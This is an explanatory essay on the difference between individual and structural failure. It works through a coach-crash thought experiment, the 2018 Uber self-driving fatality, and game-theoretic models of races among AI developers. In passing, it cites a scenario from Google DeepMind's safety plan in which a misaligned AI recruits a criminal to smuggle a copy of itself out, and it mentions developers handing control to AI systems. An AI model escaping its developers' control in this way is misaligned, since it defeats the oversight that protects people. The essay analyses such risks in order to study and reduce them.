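# Individual failure and structural failure: fools, villains and well-meaning people under pressure, in general and in the making of advanced AI

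## What separates an individual failure from a structural one?

When something goes badly wrong, people usually look for whoever caused it, and often they find someone who was careless, out of their depth or meant harm. In other cases, able and decent people caused the harm together because competition, incentives or institutions pushed each of them towards it. The difference matters in the study of industrial accidents and wars, and since about 2019 it has been part of the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

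In an invented case, a company runs coaches on a mountain road. Its mechanics can check each coach's brakes weekly, which keeps the coach off the road for half a day each time, or monthly, which is cheaper. One winter, a coach's brakes fail on a descent and twelve passengers die.

In one version of the story, the manager does not understand brakes and misreads the mechanics' reports, which show that the linings are nearly gone. In another, the manager understands the reports but sends the coach out hoping for a wreck, because the insurer will pay more for one than any buyer would pay for the coach. In the last version, the manager knows her trade and cares about her passengers. Four rival companies on the same road have switched to monthly brake checks and cut their fares by a fifth. Passengers can compare fares but can't tell how well the brakes are maintained. If she keeps the weekly checks,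 her company will close within the year and her passengers will ride with the rivals. She switches to monthly checks, as each of the rivals did before her for much the same reason, and a lining wears out in the third week.

If a competent manager had replaced the one who misread the figures, or an honest one had replaced the one who wanted the insurance money, the passengers would probably have lived. Each of these is an *individual failure*, meaning harm that a more competent or better-intentioned person in the same position would probably have avoided. Replacing the manager who had four rivals would change much less. Her successor would face the same rivals and the same accounts, and if he insisted on weekly checks, he would soon lose passengers to coaches no safer than hers were. This is a *structural failure*, meaning harm that the situation would probably have produced even with competent,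 well-meaning people in every position. *Structure* means the incentives, rules, rivals, information and institutions that shape what people in a position can do and the consequences they face for doing it. On the mountain road, passengers can see the fares but not the state of the brakes, and there is no law on inspections.

All five managers would prefer that everyone on the road check weekly and charge a little more, but none of them can bring this about alone. Economists and political scientists call this a *collective-action problem*, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had chosen together. Structure can also do more lopsided damage. Edge's *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* describes cases in which a few people make large, certain and immediate profits from harming everyone else, while the losses are spread so thinly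 that no loser has much reason to fight back. The label "structural" fits these cases less well, because the people who profit are hardly well-meaning. But removing them achieves little while whoever replaces them can make the same profits.

The phrase "idiots and villains", a common shorthand for individual failure, combines two faults, incompetence and bad intentions. A person can have either without the other, and they need different treatment. Training would help the manager who cannot read a brake report, but it would only make the insurance fraudster more skilled. Hanlon's razor is the adage that people should never attribute to malice what stupidity adequately explains. It is useful against paranoia, but it offers only those two explanations, and neither fits the manager with the four rivals.

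### The ladder of mental states

Much real conduct falls between that of the fool and that of the villain, and criminal law has had to make finer distinctions. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute drafted for the US states, defines four states of mind that can make a person guilty, none of which is present in a blameless accident.

| State of mind | Test, in short | A manager whose coach crashes |
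|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Wants the passengers dead |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that the result will follow | Wants only the insurance money, but knows that the fall will kill whoever is aboard |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Has read that the linings are thin, and sends the coach out to avoid cancelling a trip |
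| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | Never opens the reports |
| Blameless accident | A reasonable person would not have seen the risk | Fits a new part with a hidden flaw that no check could have shown |

Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in the US Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States* (2021) uses two drivers to illustrate the most blameworthy states of mind. One deliberately drives into a neighbour he hates. The other, making a getaway, sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going, although he would have preferred a clear road. Kagan ranks recklessness and negligence lower because they involve too little concern about a risk of injury. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who was not even negligent is normally not guilty, except of minor violations and offenses for which a legislature has plainly chosen to impose absolute liability.

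For recklessness and negligence, the code also requires a gross deviation from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do "in the actor's situation". This test is close to the comparison that defines an individual failure, and it is hard to apply to the manager with the four rivals. She knows that monthly checks carry a risk, and she takes it. Her lawyer would point out that all five companies did the same, and a prosecutor would answer that a whole trade can be reckless at once. So a structural failure may involve one or more reckless people, and calling the harm structural does not settle whether anyone did wrong.

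### How the distinction entered the debate on AI

A *frontier AI company* builds the most capable AI models of its time. There are only a handful, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition among them, combined with the rivalry between the United States and China, as having few precedents outside wartime. One of the main dangers that safety researchers study in these companies' systems is *misalignment*, when an AI system pursues ends that its developer did not intend.

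By the late 2010s, most writers on the dangers of AI divided them into two kinds. *Misuse risk* is the risk that someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for instance by faking a video of a politician. *Accident risk*, which includes misalignment, is the risk that an AI system does harm by behaving in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse is much like the villain's kind of failure, and accident is much like the fool's.

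Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. People then think mainly of policies aimed at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to widen a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. If they did contribute, that harm fits neither category, because nobody misused the trains and they ran as designed.

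Individual and structural accounts of failure differ on how much changing one agent would reduce the risk. Someone worried about misuse imagines altering a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, and someone worried about accidents imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both expect the change to cut the risk considerably. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations it would make little difference. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, adds a practical reason to look at the slope. Many different people might set off the snow, and anyone who relied on stopping them would have to stop them all. *Structural risk* is therefore risk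 that arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one of them would not remove.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how AI changes structure, and in particular whether it could push even competent and well-intentioned decision-makers into damaging or risky choices. Their main example is nuclear deterrence. A state deters a nuclear attack by being able to strike back after one, so it keeps some of its missiles and submarines where an enemy cannot find and destroy them. AI that collects and processes sensor data better might find them. A government that feared losing its weapons to a first strike would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. A war might follow in which no AI system did any of the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was.

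They also ask the reverse, how structure affects which AI systems people build and how much danger they accept in building them. Besides a fatal Uber crash in 2018, they discuss autonomous weapons. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that such weapons could go wrong, but he expected the United States to turn to them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". One official's or one country's caution has little effect here, because the outcome depends on what the other side does.

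*AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019) takes up this argument with a hypothetical AI system. The system forecasts that in five years maize yields will fall by 20% in a region that grows a tenth of the world's crop. Prices rise sharply, growers hoard their stocks, and a powerful country whose land is failing has a motive to annex its neighbour's farmland. The forecast may be accurate, and its makers may have meant only to help governments prepare. Better engineering would not remove the problem and might make it worse, since people act more readily on a forecast they trust.

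By 2022 the threefold list was common enough that *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) mentioned accident, misuse and structural risks in passing, with a footnote to Zwetsloot and Dafoe. But structural risks still received a smaller share of the work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI safe, lists them beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes, but concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It treats structural risks as a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own approach. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) still objected that the common division into misuse and accident leaves out structural risks.

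### Whether "structural" means that nobody is at fault

Google DeepMind's plan defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several agents "where no single agent is at fault". Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead ask what would have happened if one agent had behaved differently. Fault is a different question, since the five coach managers may all be at fault even though none of them alone could have made the road safe. *TASRA* (2023) classifies large-scale AI risks using separate questions about whose actions lead to the risk, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately.

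In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) thinks the usual vocabulary hides middling fault. He expects people to deploy AI recklessly and negligently unless regulation prevents it, as with any technology that can do great harm to outsiders. "Accident" makes the resulting harm sound unforeseeable, while "misuse" makes it sound like the work of a supervillain. Krueger thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal gain. The two words suggest the lowest and highest levels of legal fault and leave out the levels between them.

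Several readers disputed what the words imply. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and crashes through the front door of a shop. That is an accident, and people would certainly blame him. Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds as if no one in particular was at fault. Krueger agreed this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only take more care, when their incentives push them to take less. Much of the exchange was about connotation, as Byrnes suspected, and he and Krueger were closer on the substance. Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover every case, and gave the example of a war in which each side's AI does what its generals want and humanity dies in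 the crossfire.

Krueger also holds that the large majority of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, is structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives a reason to be wary of such proportions. It treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. One can sensibly ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular danger, or how far a change in incentives would reduce it, but not what share of all risk is structural. The post's author wrote in a comment under it that things go wrong through malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of all three. That seems right for coaches too, since a real crash on the mountain road might easily involve a tired mechanic, a manager who skimmed the reports and pressure from four cheaper rivals.

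### Why the diagnosis matters

If a coach company's manager cannot read a brake report, the company needs a better manager. But if competition has pushed five sound managers into cutting brake checks to once a month, dismissing one of them leaves her successor with the same choice. The remedy is a rule that binds all five companies and an inspector to enforce it. Treating an individual failure as a structural one also does harm. Changing the law on inspection intervals will not stop a manager who wrecks coaches for the insurance money, and talk of market pressure gives him an excuse.

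Barkett and colleagues suggest that people are drawn to the individual diagnosis partly because it is more comfortable than the structural one. In the individual diagnosis, an "amoral calculator" weighs the downsides of breaking a safety norm against the gain and decides to break it. Barkett and colleagues contrast this figure with competent, sincere members of an organisation who come to regard a dangerous practice as normal because it has not yet led to disaster. These people are mostly following the rules, so adding more rules is unlikely to be enough. Barkett and colleagues propose changes to who reports to whom and who has the authority to halt a release.

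In AI, the people who could do most about a danger may also be under the most pressure to leave it alone. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 surveyed experts assigned primary responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study argues that competition works against precaution, which gives developers structural reasons not to act on that responsibility unless something outside constrains them. The experts' ratings are consistent with this argument but do not prove it. If it is correct, appealing to the conscience of the people who run a frontier AI company may change little, even though they are the right people to appeal to.

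## How can one tell which kind of failure has occurred?

Whether a failure was individual or structural depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. Calling a coach crash an individual failure, for example, implies that a better manager would probably have prevented it. Nobody can run the winter again with a better manager to find out, but investigators can apply a *counterfactual test* by asking whether the harm would still have happened if one stated thing had been different. Three such tests are useful here, and they vary the person in charge, one party's conduct, and the incentives, respectively.

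### Three tests

In the *replacement test*, the investigator imagines someone of ordinary competence and decency in the same position, such as manager of the coach company, with the same incentives, rivals, budget, rules and information. If the harm would probably not have happened, it was an individual failure. The replacement has to be ordinary because a manager willing to ruin herself for her passengers could avoid almost any harm, so hardly any failure would count as structural.

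In the *one-party test*, an investigator imagines that one party had acted differently while everyone else acted as they did. The result doesn't depend on whether an ordinary person would have acted as that party did. If the manager with four cheaper rivals had kept her weekly brake checks, the twelve passengers who died might have lived, but her customers would soon have switched to the rivals. The result therefore depends on whether the investigator describes the harm as this crash, which the manager could have prevented, or as brake failures on that road, which no single manager could have ended.

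In the *incentive test*, one imagines the same people under different incentives. If a law had required all five companies to make weekly checks, the same five managers would have made them. This test shows only whether incentives contributed to the failure, and incentives also influence villains. The manager who wrecked a coach for the insurance money would have had no reason to do it if the insurer had paid only what the coach would sell for, but he is still a murderer. The incentive test therefore has to be used with the replacement test.

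| Manager | Replacement test | One-party test | Incentive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot read a brake report | A competent successor prevents the crash | Acting on the reports prevents the crash | Heavier fines do little, since he does not know that the brakes are worn |
| Wants the insurance money | An honest successor prevents the crash | Keeping the coach in the garage prevents the crash | A lower payout removes his motive |
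| Has four cheaper rivals | A successor faces the same choice, and brakes go on failing | Weekly checks may prevent this crash, but not the next one on the road | A law that binds all five companies prevents most brake failures |

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses a form of the one-party test. Its full definition of structural risks covers harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that "would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour", or by fixing the alignment or the safety controls of one system. The paper describes its four risk areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For instance, a misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself, which would be both misalignment and misuse. In such a case the paper recommends using the safeguards for both.

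DeepMind drew up the areas to group dangers that call for similar remedies. It left structural risks outside the plan's scope partly because they often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot easily supply. A company has good reason to set aside dangers that no single fix would prevent if it wants to know which ones its own engineers can deal with. The one-party test is less reliable for identifying which kind of failure has already occurred.

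### Where the one-party test breaks

The one-party test can classify individual failure as structural. Suppose two factory managers upstream of a town, each unaware of the other, empty a tank of solvent into the river on the same night to save a small disposal fee. Either tank is enough to poison the town's water, so no change in one manager's conduct would have prevented the harm. By the test, this is a structural failure, even though both managers were reckless and neither was under pressure from a rival.

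Lawyers and philosophers call this overdetermination. The poisoning fits the full definition of a structural risk in DeepMind's plan, since changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented it. But each manager is plainly at fault, so it does not fit the plan's shorter description of a structural risk as one where no single agent is at fault.

One repair, suggested here and not taken from the literature, is to imagine that all the parties are careful and decent at the same time, keep the incentives as they were, and ask whether the harm remains. At the river, both managers would pay the fee and nobody would fall ill, so the poisoning was two individual failures that happened to coincide. On the mountain road, the five managers would still have passengers who can compare fares but can't inspect brakes. Each would still lose her company if she alone checked weekly, so the brakes would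 go on failing, which makes the failure structural.

The repair works only if the investigator is strict about what "careful and decent" includes. Decent people do not automatically know that their rivals are decent, and they cannot always hold one another to a promise. If the investigator also gives the five managers perfect trust and an enforceable agreement, the collective-action problem disappears by assumption. The result also depends on how much sacrifice decency requires, since five managers who would all rather go bankrupt than skip a check would keep the road safe. Two people can agree on every fact about a disaster and still classify it differently because they expect different sacrifices from the people in charge.

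### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not assign blame, gives a second-by-second account of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

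The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, and it relied on the operator to step in.

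The car's built-in Volvo emergency braking was off. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from two systems, so Uber and Volvo had arranged for Volvo's system to switch off whenever Uber's was driving. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said that the phone playing the show was on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on a second phone.

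#### Replacing the operator, then the managers

The replacement test suggests that Vasquez's failure was individual. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which was enough to prevent the crash. Vasquez had spent about a third of her driving time looking down.

But an ordinary replacement would also have been sitting alone at night in a car that nearly always drove itself correctly. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Research on automation consistently finds that people are very poor at watching for its failures, and that they get worse as the failures get rarer. Uber seldom reviewed video from the cameras facing its operators, yet it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone ban in less than a year. A different operator would probably have saved Herzberg that night, but over thousands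 of such drives, some operator would probably have looked away at the wrong moment. Vasquez's lawyer told the judge that this was "not a question of if but when", Newsday reported.

These conditions were structural for the operator, but Uber's managers had chosen them, so the replacement test has to be repeated for the managers. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. About five months before the crash, the division had cut the crew of each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to expect jaywalkers, but had not designed its software to account for them.

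Uber's changes after the death suggest that abler managers could have done better in the same market. By December 2018 its engineers had removed the one-second delay and moved their radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Each car had a second crew member again, and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. All of this was technically possible within nine months. It is weaker evidence that a good manager would have made these changes in 2017, because the death had changed the pressures on the company. Arizona had suspended its testing, and when Uber started again, in Pittsburgh, it kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

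#### Changing one party's conduct

Several changes by a single party would probably have been enough. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's path and walking speed. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, tested a standard Volvo of the same model on a closed course, the car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

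An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death too, and so would Herzberg if she had used the crosswalk 380 feet up the road. The crash was therefore not structural by DeepMind's definition. But the one-party test doesn't help us choose among the parties. When a harm requires several lapses at once, correcting any one of them would prevent it, so everyone involved can truthfully say that somebody else could have stopped it.

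#### Changing the incentives

Arizona let companies test self-driving cars without a permit if a person was inside, while California required one. Pennsylvania issued guidance four months after the crash, and state officials told the NTSB that Uber's conduct in Tempe had strongly influenced it. Companies seeking a Pennsylvania permit have to explain how they will deal with inattentive operators. To test above 25 mph, they need either a second operator or extra training for a single one.

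Under rules like these, the same Uber managers might well have kept the second operator or watched the remaining one more closely. This is unproven, because the NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether such state rules improve safety. Uber had also been testing in California, which had issued its first testing rules in 2014, and its self-driving division still had no safety department. But Arizona's rules had not changed by the time the NTSB reported in November 2019, so even if Uber had dismissed every manager, another company could still have lawfully tested there just as Uber had.

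On this evidence, the crash was mainly a cluster of individual failures, most of them by managers, and weak state oversight made those failures more likely to end in a death.

#### A mistaken account, and the prosecutions

A more structural version of the story has circulated among people who study AI risk. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone write that engineers disabled an emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look overly cautious beside its competitors, and that a passenger died. The victim was in fact a pedestrian, and the motive is doubtful, because the NTSB traced the decisions to radar interference, braking commands that might conflict, and false alarms. The two accounts are compatible, since a car that brakes for nothing might compare badly with a rival's, but the NTSB's findings do not establish that competition drove the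 choice. The case for a structural failure is much stronger if fear of rivals led Uber to weaken the braking, because a careful person in the same job would have felt the same fear.

Prosecutors charged only the operator, Vasquez. The local county attorney's office had previously worked with Uber, so the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) took over the decision on charges and found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the Yavapai office gave no further reasons. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. A prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

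Although prosecutors did not charge Uber, the NTSB found that the company had contributed to the crash. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

### Whether "accident" hides negligence

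The NTSB published its findings as a *Highway Accident Report*, but its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attached a statement that the event "was not an accident". He argued that accidents are unforeseeable and this crash was predictable. Both uses of "accident" are common, and much of the disagreement over the categories of AI risk comes from mixing them.

Landsberg uses the word "accident" much as Krueger does. In the comments under his post, Krueger adds that a known side effect is not an accident. He later explained that he objects less to the words "accident" and "misuse" than to treating them as the only two options. The Uber case supports that objection. Nobody meant to kill Herzberg, so someone limited to those options would have to classify her death as an accident, along with failures that no one could have foreseen. Yet Uber's managers already knew that some of their operators used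 phones at the wheel.

Steven Byrnes, who had used the example of the driver with his eyes shut, pointed out in the same thread that President Jimmy Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes wants to keep a word for any outcome that an AI system's designers did not want, however reckless they were. He finds that newcomers who hear of AI killing everyone tend to assume that some person ordered it, even after he has repeatedly told them that he means something else. This is a good reason to separate intended from unintended harm but, as Byrnes accepted, not a reason to avoid finer distinctions.

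Rohin Shah worried that "structural" excuses people more than "accident" does. He allowed that "accident" can also suggest blamelessness, but thought it did not when applied to a company releasing a product. Two years later, Shah was first author on the DeepMind plan, which briefly describes structural risks as having no single agent at fault. The mistaken version of the Uber story, in which the engineers acted out of fear of their competitors, shows why his worry is reasonable. It makes the engineers look trapped and leaves out Uber's neglect of its own operators.

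Another reader of Krueger's post proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness". Rob Bensinger, who also writes on AI risk, replied that a researcher who heard of "recklessness risk" would think about an ordinary day at work, not recall feeling reckless, and conclude that the warning was meant for others. A counterfactual test is less open to this mistake because it concerns what would have happened, not how anyone felt.

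### Whether risk has a structural share

Clarke and Whittlestone object to asking what share of AI risk is structural, and they are still right despite their error about Uber. In Volvo's simulation, working emergency brakes prevented 17 of 20 collisions, or 85%. An attentive operator would probably have prevented most of the 20 as well. The two shares add up to more than 100% because each change prevents many of the same collisions. Nobody can therefore divide Herzberg's death into a part due to the brakes and a part due to the operator, and the same is true of the individual and structural causes of a larger disaster.

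In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone still accept singling out risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as people admit that the boundary is vague. Their examples include scenarios in which competent developers with no ill intent hand more and more control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise stay competitive.

Krueger's claim that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural can be restated without assigning shares of the risk to different causes. The restated claim is that if every AI developer became careful and decent tomorrow but kept the same rivals, investors and laws, most of the risk would remain. Shah and Byrnes could dispute that without arguing about the word "accident", and anyone who defends it has to explain how careful developers would still go wrong.

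## How can careful, well-meaning people produce a disaster together?

The five coach managers on the mountain road cut their brake checks because each would otherwise have lost her passengers to the others. Competition of that kind is one way decent people cause harm together, but some of the other ways involve no competition. A small calculation is enough to show how each one works and what would have to change to prevent the harm. Depending on the case, that is the rewards, the trust between the parties, the number of people who can act alone, or the people themselves.

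### Temptation and mistrust

Suppose two AI developers each choose between care and speed without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the row developer's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival takes care | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Take care | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Go fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag hunt | Rival takes care | Rival goes fast |
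|---|---|---|
| Take care | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Go fast | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The games differ only in the payoff for going fast alone, which is 4 in the *prisoner's dilemma* and 2 in the *stag hunt*. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by going fast whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival goes fast. Both developers therefore go fast and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that was certain its rival would be careful would still gain by going fast.

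The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. In this game, a developer's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival takes care with probability *p*, care brings 3*p* on average and speed brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so care is better when *p* is above one half. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to take care expects 1.8 from care and 1.6 from speed. At 40%, it expects 1.2 from care and 1.4 from speed. Two developers can still race because each doubts the other, even if both want joint care and would stick to it.

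Game theorists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium if no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for all parties to choose speed over care. In the stag hunt, it is also an equilibrium for all of them to choose care, but they can get stuck choosing speed even though they would all be better off choosing care.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI, list five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust, which is *p* in the stag hunt. The others correspond to the four payoffs: more to gain from joint care, less to lose from being careful alone, less to gain from going fast alone, and more to lose if everyone goes fast. For example, raising the payoff for being careful alone from 0 to 0.5 lowers the trust a developer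 needs from one half to one third. Askell and her coauthors assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better by learning from the leader's work, in which case there is less reason to race.

When people say that AI developers cannot stop because somebody else would build the technology anyway, they are usually describing a prisoner's dilemma. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes this with a short calculation about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If both sides pause, each gets 0. A side that builds alone wins *W* if its AI turns out safe and loses *D* if the AI causes a disaster, which happens with probability *q*. Building alone beats a joint pause only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, so it is the worse choice once *q* rises above *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold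 is 10% for someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold the game is a stag hunt, and the obstacle to a pause is each side's doubt about the other. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, likewise argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish party.

The calculation uses each side's own estimates, which can differ. Suppose two governments both think disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the chance of disaster at 20% and the other at 2%. The first would keep to a pause if it trusted the second, but the second would break it. A commenter on the post added that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save him from ageing and death may value winning far more than the post supposes. What payoffs real AI companies face is a separate question, but the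 difference between mistrust and temptation affects which remedies work. Inspections can remove mistrust, but they need penalties to deter a side that is tempted to break the pause.

### A race in which each team chooses how careful to be

Developers can also be more or less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a *capability* and chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

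A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, which measures how much it minds a rival's safe win. At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by setting its own level just below *s* − *d*, and would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *d*. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is its enmity. Overtaking is better for it if *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to overtake, which is the smaller of *d*/*e*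 and 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the algebra.

| Enmity, with a lead of 0.2 | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | None |

This is a *race to the bottom*, in which each party lowers its standards because the others do or may. The leader in the first row would like to be safer, but if it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by dropping to just under 0.3.

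Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know less. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. At the top of that range, capability adds twice as much to a team's score as dropping every precaution does.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | None | 60% |
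| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra rivals usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows no one's capability, including its own, has less to gain from cutting precautions, because it would also be cutting them in races it would have won anyway. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a definite reason to cut them. But when enmity is low and skill counts for little, a race in which every team knows every capability can be safer than one in which each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first among many.

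The danger in the model comes partly from the people in the race, since enmity is a trait of theirs, although the model is often treated as a purely structural trap. At enmity 0, every team chooses complete safety. At enmity 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster, so it is hardly well-meaning. If kinder people took over both teams in the first row and brought enmity down from 1 to 0.2, the danger would disappear, so by the replacement test that disaster is an individual failure. In a closer race, the same people would not remove the danger. With a lead of 0.05 and an enmity of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. Enmity can also come from the situation, since a decent team may dread a rival's win because it expects the rival to abuse the power. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries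 and merging teams.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, each firm puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter. Above a critical number of firms, they go on racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The model also shows that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

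### One misjudgement among many careful people

In the races above, the parties understand the danger and accept it. A group can also cause a disaster because one member makes an honest mistake. Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to publish a powerful model for anyone to download. All five want only the common good, but publishing would be dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one publishes the model, and a single release is enough to create the danger. With twenty developers, the chance rises to 88%.

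*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia for sport in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

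If another developer of equal judgement replaced the one who went ahead, the risk would still be 41%. Removing the rewards for speed wouldn't lower it either, because nobody was acting for gain. Changing who decides does lower it. If the five agree in advance that one of them will decide for all, the risk falls to 10%. If they decide by majority vote, at least three have to be wrong at once, and the risk is below 1%. Bostrom and colleagues discuss both arrangements, using "the tallest decides" as a deliberately silly version of the first. They also calculate that someone who cannot consult the others should act only if the benefits look well above zero, and should require a larger apparent benefit the more people could act.

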